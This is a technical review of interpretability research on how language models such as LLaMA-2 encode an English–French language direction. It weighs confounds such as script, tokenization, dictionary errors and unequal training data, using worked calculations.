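The two findings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different parts of the model's activity. Karne counts every active feature, including many that represent what a sentence is about, which stays the same in both scripts. Verma and colleagues select only the neurons and features that distinguish languages. Their selection is closer to what a language direction measures, since subtracting translations removes most of the shared meaning.

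In one of Karne's comparisons, unrelated sentences had a similarity of 0.28 across the two Serbian scripts, but only 0.19 between Serbian and English. Something that distinguishes Serbian from English seems to persist when the script changes. It could be an abstract marker of language, but it could also be grammar or the amount of training text. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from 30 sentences and one family of models.

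### Two languages in one script

The opposite experiment keeps the script and changes the language. In *Neural FOXP2*, Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried to make LLaMA-3 8B answer in Hindi or Spanish when the prompt doesn't specify a language. They found sparse features that respond more to the target language than to English and that raise the probability of target-language words. They then shifted these features along the main directions in which matched English and target-language prompts differ.

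Saha and colleagues measured the total probability of target-language tokens minus that of English tokens at the start of the answer. This rose from −0.55 to 0.30 for Hindi and from −0.52 to 0.30 for Spanish. A separate language-identification score for Spanish rose from 0.14 to 0.80. They present Spanish as a control for script. They argue that if the method only pushed the model from Latin letters to Devanagari, it should fail for Spanish, which also uses Latin letters.

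This is a good argument against script as the explanation of the Spanish result. It is weaker for Hindi because the researchers build a separate edit for each language, so the Hindi edit could work through Devanagari even if the Spanish one works through something else. Hindi written in Latin letters would test this directly, but the researchers excluded such text.

A shared script does not rule out spelling as an explanation. Spanish has accents, the letter "ñ" and its own common endings, which distinguish it from English within the Latin alphabet. The token measure may even favour such differences. Saha and colleagues identified Spanish tokens by matching them against a word list and removed fragments that the two languages share, which leaves tokens whose spelling is more distinctively Spanish. The control therefore rules out a switch between writing systems, which was already implausible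 for English–French, but spelling differences remain a plausible explanation.

### Accents and letter sequences

A model may not represent accents at all, because it receives "école" as one or more tokens from its vocabulary, not as the shapes of its letters. When a word is a single token, the model has to learn about the accent indirectly, for example from misspellings or from texts that discuss spelling. Accents are therefore less likely to contribute to an unembedding direction than capitals, which are closely linked to the start of a sentence and so affect where a token appears.

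The nearest experimental evidence comes from romanised text. Verma and colleagues made two Latin-script versions of languages such as Hindi, one with diacritics and one without. The two versions had only limited overlap in their language-specific neurons and features, so diacritics alone can matter. But romanised Hindi with full diacritics is rare in training data, whereas French is normally written with accents. Spanish, which already uses Latin script, kept a larger overlap than the other languages in the romanisation test. French was not tested, but it should resemble Spanish more than Hindi in this respect.

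Park and colleagues do not report a version of English⇒French without capitalised or accented words. One could build it from pairs such as "king" and "roi" or "house" and "maison", then project the discarded pairs, such as "already" and "déjà", onto it. If the discarded pairs still aligned with the new direction, accents and capitals could not be what gives the original pairs a common direction. Averaging fewer pairs gives a noisier direction, so the fair comparison is with directions built from random lists of the same length. The test would not rule out an effect of letter sequences, because the remaining French words would still contain sequences typical of French.

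For directions built from hidden states, the corresponding test is to strip the accents from French passages and measure how far their scores fall. But a large fall would be hard to interpret, because the tokenizer may also split "ecole" differently from "école".

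## How do word splitting and inexact translation distort the pairs?

Park and colleagues left out words such as "princess", which LLaMA-2 splits into "prin" and "cess", because they have no unembedding vector of their own. The model predicts such a word in two steps:

log P(princess | x) = log P(prin | x) + log P(cess | x, prin)

The model calculates the first term from λ(x), but the second from the new hidden state it computes after adding "prin" to the text, so no fixed vector gives this sum when multiplied with λ(x) alone. Using γ(prin) instead doesn't work, because "prin" can also begin other words. Restricting the list to single-token words removes more French words than English ones.

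### The French words that remain

LLaMA-2's vocabulary comes from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary is full. Roughly, a word becomes a single token if it is frequent enough in the sample. If the sample contains 25 times as much English as French, a French word must be 25 times as common within French as an English word is within English to reach the same count. The French words that become single tokens are therefore mostly very common ones, such as "ami", "année" and "maison".

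Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, compared how many tokens current tokenizers use for 1,997 English news sentences and their professional French translations. The ratio of French to English tokens ranged from 1.31 for a Mistral tokenizer to 1.58 for Llama 3's. Part of the excess comes from length, since the French text has 18 per cent more characters. The rest comes from splitting French text into smaller pieces. Llama 3's tokenizer uses 33 per cent more tokens per character for French than for English.

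Serval did not measure LLaMA-2, whose vocabulary is about a quarter the size of Llama 3's. A small vocabulary does not necessarily put French at a disadvantage. CroissantLLM, a model for French and English, has 32,000 tokens, the same number as LLaMA-2, and its ratio was 1.12 on a second set of 1,000 parallel sentences, compared with 1.51 for Llama 3. Serval also trained several tokenizers on European Parliament proceedings, varying only the share of French. The ratio was about 1.82 with no French in the sample and 1.17 with 25 per cent French. Raising the share to 75 per cent reduced the French token count by only another 2.3 per cent. Serval's company is developing a tokenizer for French, but others can repeat most of the counts because they come from public tokenizers.

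The shortage of single-token French words therefore comes largely from the text used to build the vocabulary. French words can also enter the vocabulary because English spells them the same way, as with "table" and "important". If such a word is its own translation, the difference between the pair's vectors is zero, so including the pair shortens the average difference but doesn't change its direction.

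Directions averaged from the hidden states of whole passages do not need single-token words, but French passages still take more tokens than English ones. At Llama 3's ratio, an English sentence of 20 tokens becomes a French one of about 32. An average over all tokens therefore includes more word fragments and later text positions in French. Elision explains little of the difference in token count. When Serval changed a tokenizer to separate "l'" and "qu'" from the following word, the French token count fell by only about 0.2 per cent.

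### Tokens with more than one use

Even a single-token word may share its token with other words. Park and colleagues give the examples "bas" and "est", French for "down" and "east". LLaMA-2 also uses "bas" to begin "basalt" and "basilica", and "est" to begin "estuary" and "estrogen", so each token's vector has to fit the English uses too. Park and colleagues write that they cannot correct for this and that it adds "a lot of noise" to their results. Even within French, "est" much more often means "is" than "east".

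Some whole words coincide too. "Pain" is French for "bread", "chat" for "cat" and "coin" for "corner", and the model has one vector for both meanings. To see the effect on the log-odds, let f be the French word in its intended sense and e its English translation. Let r(x) be the probability of the token in its English uses, divided by its probability as f. The token's total probability is then 1 + r(x) times that of f, which adds a term to the log-odds:

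log [P(token | x) / P(e | x)] = log [P(f | x) / P(e | x)] + log (1 + r(x))

Suppose that after an English text, a model gives French "pain" a probability of 0.0002 and "bread" 0.0098, so the intended log-odds of "pain" over "bread" are −3.89. If English "pain" has a probability of 0.005, then r(x) is 25, the extra term is 3.26 and the log-odds rise to −0.63. After a French text, suppose the probabilities of French "pain" and "bread" are swapped, and English "pain" is so unlikely that the extra term is only 0.01. The difference in log-odds between the two texts then shrinks from 7.78 to 4.53. The extra term also depends on the topic, since English "pain" is more likely in a medical text than in a recipe.

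The term is never negative, so shared French tokens cannot offset one another. A shared token on the English side adds a similar term with a minus sign. For example, "coin" in the pair "coin" and "pièce" becomes more likely after French texts because it is also the French word for "corner". This also brings English and French texts closer together, so shared spellings on either side weaken the direction.

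Word fragments add noise to the direction, but they can also bias it. "Basalt" and "estrogen" have little in common, so their separate influences shrink in the average. But if French tokens begin longer words more often than their English partners do, the average also includes the difference between a word piece and a whole word, and adding more pairs would not remove it. A researcher could at least estimate the problem by counting how often each token stands for the intended word in a large corpus, then rebuilding the direction without the pairs whose tokens do so least often.

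### Words as sequences of vectors

*Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to keep words that have several tokens. It reports that single-token words make up less than 1 per cent of the entries in Open Multilingual WordNet, a database that groups words from many languages by meaning. Keeping only single-token words would discard a smaller share of everyday vocabulary, because the database also lists rare words and multi-word expressions.

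One approach represents each word as a frame, an ordered sequence of vectors in which none is a weighted sum of the others. For "princess" in LLaMA-2, the first vector would be the one for the token "prin" and the second the one for "cess". The order matters because the same tokens can form different words. Gemma 2 models split "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish word "mitad" ("half") into "mit" and "ad". Averaging the two vectors would give both words the same representation.

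To compare a word A of k₁ tokens with a word B of k₂ tokens, Valois and colleagues match the vectors by position:

ρ(A, B) = (⟨a₁, b₁⟩ + ⟨a₂, b₂⟩ + …) / √(k₁k₂)

The vectors have length one, the brackets denote the causal inner product, and the sum stops at the end of the shorter word. A concept such as "woman" is the frame closest to all the words for it. Subtracting the frame for "man" from the frame for "woman" and taking the frame nearest to the result gives a gender concept, much as averaging differences does for single tokens.

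Valois and colleagues tested the idea on the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3 models. More than 99 per cent of the words met the independence condition, but this is weak support because a few vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions will almost always meet it. Words also projected positively onto the frame for their own meaning, while random frames stayed near zero. Some of this agreement is automatic, since each word helps to define the frame for its meaning.

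They then used frames to guide text generation. At each step, the method takes the k most likely next tokens and chooses the one that brings the hidden states closest to a given concept. They tested this quantitatively on one concept, woman minus man. Larger values of k moved the text further towards that concept, and the effect was strongest in Hindi and Thai among Llama 3.1's eight supported languages. They measured this movement with the same correlation that the method maximises, so the result is little evidence of how readers would judge the text.

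They did not build an English–French frame, which would include far more words but would still be affected by token count. By the formula, a one-token word and a four-token word can have a correlation of at most 1/√4 = 0.5, even if their first vectors are identical. Since French words tend to have more tokens, part of the difference between an English frame and a French one would come from token count. Nguyen and Leng's contrasting prompts would have the same problem, since French prompts also tend to have more tokens.

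### Errors in bilingual dictionaries

The words in a pair may also differ in meaning. The accuracy of automatically built dictionaries gives a rough idea of how often this happens. In *word2word*, Choe and colleagues compared their translations of 1,500 test words with those in MUSE, a collection of 110 bilingual dictionaries. The first-ranked translation agreed with MUSE for 83.6 per cent of words from English to French and 80.7 per cent from French to English.

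To reach this level, they had to correct for words that merely occur together. For instance, in "apple juice" and "jus de pomme", "juice" appears alongside "pomme" as regularly as "apple" does. Choosing the French word that occurs most often in the translated sentences gave only 18.7 per cent from English to French.

MUSE is itself an imperfect standard. In *Lost in Evaluation*, Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019) had annotators check its test sets for German, Danish, Bulgarian, Arabic and Hindi, and about a quarter of the entries were proper nouns. *Don't Forget Cheap Training Signals Before Building Unsupervised Bilingual Word Embeddings* (2022) used a simpler filter based on a list of names, which removed about 10 per cent on average, so the figure depends on the method and probably on the languages. Names are poorly suited to building a language direction because many, such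 as "Paris", are the same in English and French.

Kementchedjhieva and colleagues also found that MUSE lacks many valid translations. They examined 125 English words for which one system had matched the Bulgarian entry in MUSE and another had not. In 54 per cent of these cases, the second system had given a valid translation in a different grammatical form, and in another 19 per cent MUSE lacked a synonym or a sense. Only 27 per cent reflected real differences in quality. They did not study French, but French also has many forms per word. The first four translations of "exceptional" in *word2word* are "exceptionnel", "exceptionnelle", "exceptionnels" and "exceptionnelles". Some of the 16.4 per cent of English–French translations that disagree with MUSE are therefore probably correct.

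*Automatic Construction of Clean Broad-Coverage Translation Lexicons* shows other kinds of mismatch in a lexicon extracted from an English–French corpus in the 1990s. One entry pairs the noun "protection" with the adjective "protégé", and another pairs "right" with "immédiatement". Dictionaries give at least four translations of "appoint" ("nommer", "engager", "fixer" and "désigner"), but translators also often use "instituer" when the object is a commission or a task force.

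Such errors damage a language direction less than they damage a translation system. The average depends only on which English and French words are on the list, not on how they are paired, so even "right" and "immédiatement" contribute the full difference between the languages. An experiment with random target-language words, discussed with the language-identity probes, tests how much correct translation matters. Suppose seven of 46 pairs were wrong, and each error added an unrelated difference three times as long as the language difference. Together, the errors would shift the average by about 3√7/46 = 0.17 times the length of the language difference, and the average would still have a cosine of 0.985 with the intended direction.

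### Differences between accepted translations

Two words can be each other's standard translation and still differ in use. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, measured this for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They used word vectors trained separately on each language's Wikipedia. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. For each word, they found the 100 nearest neighbours and translated them into the other language. They then correlated the word's similarities to its neighbours with its translation's similarities to the translated neighbours. They repeated this in the other direction and averaged the results.

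"Beautiful" and "beau" align poorly. The nearest English neighbours of "beautiful" include "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities above 0.5, but their French translations have similarities of only 0.20 to 0.32 with "beau". The nearest neighbours of "beau" include "frère" and "père", probably because French uses it in "beau-frère" ("brother-in-law") and "beau-père" ("father-in-law"). In *Quantifying Semantic Alignment Across Languages*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan used an earlier version of the measure and obtained 0.94 for "Friday" and "vendredi" but 0.5 for "worker" and "ouvrier". "Ouvrier" usually means a manual worker, so it appears more often in texts about industry. The two versions select neighbours differently, so their scores are not directly comparable.

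Averaged over all languages in the 2020 study, number words, terms for time and close family relations scored between 0.49 and 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "water" 0.28 and "feather" 0.12. These scores are not percentages of shared meaning, because even English averaged only 0.53 when Thompson and colleagues compared it with itself, using vectors trained on two different collections of text. The scores also correlated only moderately (0.33) with people's ratings of 201 Dutch–English translation pairs, though the correlation rose to 0.60 for averages over subject areas.

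In *Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment*, Karidi, Grossman and Abend (2024) compared several such measures on 16 languages, including French, and likewise found them more reliable for subject areas than for single words. Correlations between the measures were around 0.5 for single words but reached 0.93 for subject areas. The scores are therefore a better guide to which kinds of words to list than to which individual pairs to remove.

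Studies disagree on whether concrete words are a safer choice. Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between concreteness and alignment, but Lewis et al. (2023) found in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones across 35 languages.

Choosing words by meaning alone can also introduce a spelling difference. In one measure that Karidi and colleagues tested, the best-aligned words were "March", "August" and "January", which lose their capital letter in French. Family and number words avoid this problem. Family words also specify gender in both languages, as in "father" and "père", so they do not add the shift towards masculine forms that "small" and "petit" do. Both groups still need checking for shared spellings and second meanings. The English word "son" is also French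 for "his" or "her", "six" is the same in both languages, and "neuf" means both "nine" and "new".

### Mismatches that averaging does not remove

Even a modest difference that recurs from pair to pair can outweigh many translation errors. If half the pairs shifted towards the masculine by as much as they shifted towards French, the average would have a cosine of only 0.89 with the intended direction, compared with 0.985 in the example with seven wrong translations. The main types of mismatch need different controls:

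| Mismatch | Effect on the average | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation or different sense | shrinks with more pairs | keep only pairs in which each word is the other's best translation |
| French token that begins English words | influence of single words shrinks, contrast between piece and whole word remains | drop tokens that mostly begin other words |
| Same spelling, different meaning | remains and weakens the direction | exclude spellings that occur as words in both languages |
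| Masculine forms for genderless English words | remains | include feminine forms, or use words without gendered forms |
| Formal word paired with an informal one | remains if one language is usually more formal | combine dictionaries from different kinds of text |
| Different typical topics | remains if French words lean towards the same subjects | compare directions from several subject areas |
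| More tokens in French | remains in hidden-state directions | match or balance token counts |

Requiring each word to be the other's best translation would remove many accidental pairs, such as "right" and "immédiatement", but not recurring differences, because a masculine adjective or a slang word can be the best translation in both directions. *Word2word* translates "taule", an informal word for prison, as "slammer", which suits the film subtitles it comes from but would be unusual in an encyclopedia.

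Matching token counts is easy for single words, since the single-token filter already does it for unembedding directions. For hidden-state directions, a researcher could compare words or sentences with the same number of tokens in both languages. But French sentences that are as short in tokens as their English versions may contain unusually many common words and English-like spellings. A researcher could avoid part of this selection by balancing the pairs, so that half have more tokens in French and half have more in English by the same amount. Length then cancels in the average, as capital letters do in the set of four words for "April". Pairs with more tokens in English are harder to find, but the two halves need not match in sentence quality or length as long as they cover similar subjects.

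Using several dictionaries tests whether the choice of pairs affects the direction. Park and colleagues and Marinov and colleagues took their pairs from different sources, but they also used different models, so their results do not isolate the effect of the dictionary. A direct test would build one direction from each source in the same model and calculate the cosine between the two. A value below 1 would not by itself show that the dictionaries differ, because each average contains leftover differences from its own words. If every pair contains the same language difference of length 1 and an unrelated difference of length σ, two separate lists of n pairs have an expected cosine of about:

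1 / (1 + σ²/n)

With n = 46 and σ = 5, this is 0.65 even though both lists measure the same thing. Agreement between dictionaries should therefore be compared with agreement between two random halves of one dictionary, using lists of equal length throughout. If directions from different dictionaries agree less than directions from the two halves, the choice of dictionary matters. Even if they agree equally well, they could share a bias, since GPT-4 and *word2word* may both give masculine forms more often than feminine ones.

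## How does the unequal amount of English and French training text enter?

LLaMA-2's training text contained about 560 times as much English as French. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model, lists 89.70 per cent English, 0.17 per cent German, 0.16 per cent French and 0.13 per cent Spanish. Another 8.38 per cent has no identified language, partly because it includes program code. If the percentages hold for tokens as well as for documents, the two trillion training tokens included about 3.2 billion tokens of French, which is still a large amount of text.

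### The offset from training-data shares

Suppose a text gives no clue to its language, as at the very start of a document. A model whose predictions match its training data would then give French and English odds equal to their training-data shares. The language term, which is the log-odds of French against English, would be:

ln(0.0016 / 0.897) ≈ −6.33

The figure is approximate because Meta identified the languages with fastText, an automatic classifier. It would be −6.42 if all the unidentified text were counted as English, and −5.91 if 1 per cent of it were French.

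Most texts do contain clues. For texts written in a single language, Bayes' rule splits the language term into the training-data shares and the evidence in the text:

log [P(French | x) / P(English | x)] = log [French share / English share] + log [P(x | French) / P(x | English)]

The last term compares how probable the text x is among French texts and among English ones. Suppose each token of a French text is ten times as likely in French as in English, adding 2.30 to the log-odds each time. With LLaMA-2's shares, the probability of French would be 15 per cent after two tokens and 64 per cent after three. With equal shares, it would be 91 per cent after one. A few tokens are therefore enough to outweigh the unequal shares, but the −6.33 stays in the sum however long the text is.

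The offset is part of the language term, which is the same in every translation pair, so averaging over pairs does not remove it. For a text without clues, the three invented pairs with word terms of 0, −0.69 and +1.10 have log-odds of −6.33, −7.02 and −5.23, which average −6.19.

The same calculation for the other language directions of Park and colleagues gives very different results:

| Direction | Training-data shares (per cent) | Offset |
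|---|---|---|
| English⇒French | 89.70 and 0.16 | −6.33 |
| French⇒German | 0.16 and 0.17 | +0.06 |
| French⇒Spanish | 0.16 and 0.13 | −0.21 |
| German⇒Spanish | 0.17 and 0.13 | −0.27 |

All four directions passed the leave-one-out test, including the three with almost no offset, so translation pairs can share a direction without a large difference in training data. This is good evidence that the English–French direction reflects more than the training share, though it doesn't show how much the share contributes. The table also helps explain why zero worked as the dividing line between French and Spanish texts. For English and French, the best line could be several units away from zero.

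### A correct prior or a confound?

The offset is correct as a prediction for new texts that come from the same mixture as the training data. A model that gave French and English equal odds at the start of each document would predict those texts worse. In this sense, −6.33 is the model's prior for French, its estimate before any evidence from the text.

The same number is a confound for anyone who wants the direction to represent the French language, because it comes from the corpus rather than French itself. For sorting texts, the offset matters only if the mix of languages differs from that in the training data. In a collection with equal numbers of English and French texts, the threshold for an ideal model's score should be −6.33 instead of zero, because any score above −6.33 means that the text itself is evidence for French.

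A large offset in the scores does not necessarily mean a large change in the direction. The softmax rule has no separate constant for each token, so the offset must come from the dot product of hidden states and unembedding vectors. All hidden states may share a component, in which case moving every French unembedding vector against it lowers the score of all French tokens by the same amount in every text.

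How far the French vectors must move depends on the length of the common component. Suppose that, with equal shares of English and French text, the average English–French difference would have length 1 and be perpendicular to the common component. If the common component has length 50, the French vectors need to move by only 6.33/50 = 0.13, and the new direction has a cosine of 0.99 with the old one. If it has length 5, they need to move by 1.27, and the cosine falls to 0.62. A model could also leave the unembedding vectors alone and shift its hidden states towards English, which would leave the direction unchanged. All three cases produce the same scores, so tracing the offset requires examining the vectors as well.

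### Rare words and the causal inner product

French words are also rare tokens in LLaMA-2's training text. If "roi" is as common within French as "king" is within English, its token occurs about 560 times less often. An English–French direction could therefore overlap with a more general direction for token rarity.

Park and colleagues built such a direction, frequent⇒infrequent, from 32 pairs of English synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". It overlapped strongly with many concepts that should be separable from it when measured with the ordinary dot product, and these overlaps were much smaller with the causal inner product. The strong overlaps were an exception in LLaMA-2, where the dot product otherwise worked surprisingly well and most separable concepts were close to perpendicular. In Gemma-2B, a Google model, the dot product did not capture the structure of the concepts, but the causal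 inner product still did.

A likely reason is that rarity accounts for much of the spread among unembedding vectors, and the causal inner product evens out that spread. Suppose three independent axes have variances of 9, 1 and 1, and the first is rarity. A concept at (1, 2, 0) and a rarity direction at (3, 0, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.42. Dividing each product by the variance of its axis reduces the cosine to 0.12, so some overlap remains.

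This correction changes how angles between unembedding vectors are measured. It doesn't change the log-odds, because the dot product of a hidden state and an unembedding difference doesn't depend on that measurement, so the offset of −6.33 remains. The formula also doesn't include the training-data shares, because the covariance counts every token once.

The synonym pairs also measure something narrower than the difference between English and French. Both words in a pair are English, and "terrible" is stronger than "bad" as well as rarer. A French word can be rare in the corpus but common in French texts, as "roi" and "maison" are. An English–French direction perpendicular to frequent⇒infrequent could therefore still contain an effect of the unequal amounts of training text that rare English words do not have.

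A more direct test would compare the pairs with one another. A researcher could calculate each pair's frequency gap, which is the logarithm of the French token's frequency divided by the English token's, and check whether pairs with a larger gap project further onto the direction. This would let the researcher estimate the projection of a pair with no gap. In LLaMA-2 the estimate would be unreliable, because most of the gaps probably lie around −6 and few if any are near zero. In a model trained on equal amounts of both languages, the gaps would fall on both sides of zero.

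### Two copies of English

Training a model on two copies of one language lets researchers vary each copy's share of the training text while keeping everything else the same. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, did this with English, using a method that two research groups had introduced in 2020. They duplicated a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens, giving each token a twin with its own ID and vector, and randomly assigned every passage of their English books to one copy or the other. The result is a cloned language, with the same sentences but separate tokens.

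A token and its twin are the only translation pair that differs in language alone. *PreAlign* (2024), which also uses a clone of English, notes that the two versions have the same word distribution, tokenization and grammar, but no words in common. They don't differ in spelling or meaning, and each word has exactly one translation. In a model that has learned both copies perfectly, "king" has the same share of the first copy's probability as its twin has of the second's. The word term is then zero for every pair, so the log-odds equal the language term. If the training text contains equal amounts of both copies, the offset is also zero.

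A model could also represent the copies too similarly. *PreAlign* points out that giving twins identical input and output vectors makes the hidden states identical at every layer. The difference between twins would then be zero, so the model would have no language direction and would always give both copies the same probability. A model has to represent twins somewhat differently to continue a text in the right copy.

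Schäfer and colleagues trained models with 85 million parameters, not counting the token vectors, on 1.2 billion tokens. With a 50/50 split, the embeddings (the vectors with which a model reads its tokens) of a token and its twin had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02. With a 90/10 split it was 0.28, although an appendix gives this figure for a 95/5 split. The rarer copy also benefited from the common one. At a 10 per cent share, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on the same amount of text alone.

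Unequal shares therefore brought twins closer together. For vectors of equal length, the difference between twins is 1.40 times as long as either vector at a cosine of 0.02, and 1.20 times as long at 0.28. Since twins start from unrelated random values, part of this difference is left over from the start of training and is unrelated to language. If unembedding vectors behave like embeddings, imbalance could make a cloned-language direction cleaner by removing some of that leftover difference. Schäfer and colleagues measured similarity but did not build such a direction.

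### From clones to French

The same study repeated the comparison with real English and French, and there imbalance did not clearly raise similarity. For this test, Schäfer and colleagues ran 500 parallel passages from the European Parliament through each model and compared the hidden states of corresponding tokens. They kept the English and French vocabularies separate in some models and merged the tokens that both languages use in others. The average cosines at four of the twelve layers were:

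| Languages | Split | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and its clone | 50/50 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.46 | −0.21 |
| English and its clone | 90/10 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| English and French, separate tokens | 50/50 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.53 | −0.15 |
| English and French, separate tokens | 90/10 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| English and French, shared tokens | 50/50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
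| English and French, shared tokens | 90/10 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

At layer 10, imbalance raised the cosine by 0.44 for the clones but by at most 0.04 for English and French. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that models of this size rely on surface features, which clones share and real languages do not. They leave open whether larger models would behave differently. The clone results are thus a poor guide to how each language's share of the training text affects an English–French direction, even though they isolate that effect well for clones.

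A model trained on less French is less likely to predict French and also worse at choosing the right French word. In the French models with separate vocabularies, cutting French from 50 to 10 per cent of the training text raised French perplexity from 19.4 to 31.9. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability, so the log-probability of the correct French token fell by about ln(31.9/19.4) = 0.50 on average. This drop is smaller than the change in the offset, which goes from 0 to ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. Unlike the offset, the drop can vary between words and texts, so part of it could average out.

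### What a second language changes in English

Changing the amount of French could also affect the English words. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 matched models of 310 million parameters, some on English only and others on equal parts of English and one of eight other languages, including French.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured where 1,000 English concepts lie on 50 contrasts, for example where "wedding dress" lies between red and white. Separately trained models use different coordinates, so they first rotated one model's vectors to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words, none of which were among the 1,000 concepts. English-only models that differed only in their random starting values served as the baseline.

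In all 32 comparisons, English concepts differed more between a bilingual and an English-only model than between two English-only models. The median extra difference was 0.16 on the study's scale when both models had the same amount of English, drawn from the same documents. It was 0.53 when both had the same total training, which left the bilingual model with half as much English. The larger figure therefore combines the effect of adding a language with the effect of having less English.

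The differences were concentrated in the hidden states and were largest in the middle layers. Averaged over the comparisons with shared documents, the excess was 0.386 for hidden states and 0.014 for token embeddings. A direction built from middle-layer hidden states could therefore differ between two models partly because their English hidden states differ. The risk seems smaller for directions built from word vectors, but the study measured input vectors, not unembedding vectors. It also trained only one model for each combination of second language and training condition, so the results for French alone are less certain than the overall pattern.

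### Studies that vary the training mixture

*Double Trouble* compares models with and without a second language. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) varied the share of each language instead. They trained small models on English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese, lowering English in steps from 90 to 20 per cent and dividing the rest equally among the other four. This raises the French share from 2.5 to 20 per cent and changes the offset from ln(0.025/0.9) = −3.58 to zero. All models used a tokenizer built from equal amounts of the five languages, so the vocabulary stayed the same as the training shares changed.

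A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that reproduces part of a model's computation with sparse features, whose influence researchers can trace from layer to layer. With every training mixture, the 12-layer models had features in the middle layers that respond to several languages, and more language-specific features near the input and output. A model trained without any English had the same structure, so the shared middle layers do not depend on English being dominant.

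The languages' shares of the training text did affect the features specific to each language. The overlap between other languages' features and English features rose from 77 to 84 per cent as the English share increased. Dominant languages also had fewer features that were active on most of their tokens. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that English acts as a default output language, which needs fewer explicit markers.

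If this is right, the English–French direction could be made up of different components in different models. Suppose a model trained on equal amounts of English and French marks English with a vector e and French with a vector f, which are perpendicular and equally long. Its direction is then f − e. If a model trained mostly on English marks only French, its direction is f, and the cosine between f and f − e is 0.71. Both directions would separate French from English, but f would represent only the presence of French.

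The vocabulary can have its own effect, so it helps to hold it fixed. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) varied only the tokenizer. They trained billion-parameter models on equal amounts of English and a second language, which in some cases was French. When the tokenizer gave the second language more of the vocabulary, the models represented its sentences more similarly to their English translations, mainly in the first half of the layers. An English-heavy tokenizer can therefore make a model represent the two languages less similarly even when their training shares are equal. Comparing LLaMA-2 with a balanced model would mix the effects of the tokenizer and the training shares.

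Other results differ on whether having a small share of the training text brings a language closer to the others or sets it apart. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) found stronger alignment for languages with more data, such as Swedish and Estonian, and suggests that a model isolates a language for which it has little text, the opposite of the result for clones. Both results can hold if a model needs a certain amount of text to learn what two real languages have in common, whereas clones have everything in common from the start. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) reports that moderate imbalance improved performance in English, Dutch and Chinese, and that extreme imbalance helped less. But performance is only indirect evidence about geometry, and in von Rad and colleagues' models better alignment did not lead to more transfer between languages.

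Language would still matter if the amounts of English and French text were equal. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained very small models on invented facts in two artificial languages, with equal amounts of text in each. They varied how strongly the facts were correlated with the language, for instance by describing more of the people born in a given year in one language than in the other. The stronger the correlation, the more the models separated the languages and the less often they recalled a fact in the language they had not learned it in. A corpus with equal amounts of English and French could therefore still produce a strong language direction if the two halves covered different subjects.

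### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have built an English–French direction in both a balanced model and an English-heavy one and compared the results. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports the closest finding, which is that the match between directions from trained probes and the vocabulary depends on the languages in the training data.

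CroissantLLM's developers trained it on equal proportions of English and French, so comparing it with LLaMA-2 could help show the effect of unequal training text. But the models also differ in size, vocabulary and choice of texts, any of which could cause a difference between their English–French directions. The cosine between the two models' directions would also be meaningless without first aligning their coordinates, as Mukherjee and colleagues did.

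Matched models would avoid most of these problems. Schäfer and colleagues trained English–French models with 90/10, 50/50 and 10/90 splits and the same vocabulary. A researcher could build an English–French direction and a rarity direction in each model and measure the angle between them, without having to align the models with each other. If the training share affects the English–French direction through rarity, the French end should overlap with rare words in the English-heavy model and with common words in the French-heavy one, with little overlap at 50/50. If the share has no effect, the overlap should be about the same in all three.

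If the pairs had only the training share in common, their projections in the leave-one-out test should fall to around zero in the balanced model. Projections that stayed well above zero would have to come from language itself, spelling or other differences that remain when the amounts of text are equal. Each split would need several training runs, because even models trained on identical data differ somewhat by chance.

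## Do the angles between language directions show that language is a separate concept?

Park and colleagues measured how much language directions overlap in LLaMA-2, using unembedding directions and the causal inner product. English⇒French overlapped strongly with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish but was nearly perpendicular to German⇒Spanish. They attribute this to German⇒Spanish not involving French. With the ordinary dot product, English⇒French had little overlap with any of the three.

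Each direction gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the causal cosine between two directions equals the correlation between their scores. This value is near zero for English⇒French and German⇒Spanish, so tokens that score as more French than English do not tend to score as either more Spanish than German or more German than Spanish.

### One vector for each language

Simple algebra predicts this pattern. Suppose the model has one vector for each language, e for English, f for French, g for German and s for Spanish, and that these vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. English⇒French is then f − e and French⇒German is g − f, and their product is:

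(f − e)·(g − f) = f·g − f·f − e·g + e·f = −1

Both differences have length √2, so the cosine is −1/2. For English⇒French and German⇒Spanish, (f − e)·(s − g) contains only products of different languages, so the cosine is 0. The full set of predictions is:

| Directions | Shared language | Predicted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| English⇒French, French⇒German | French | −1/2 |
| English⇒French, French⇒Spanish | French | −1/2 |
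| English⇒French, German⇒Spanish | none | 0 |
| French⇒German, French⇒Spanish | French | +1/2 |
| French⇒German, German⇒Spanish | German | −1/2 |
| French⇒Spanish, German⇒Spanish | Spanish | +1/2 |

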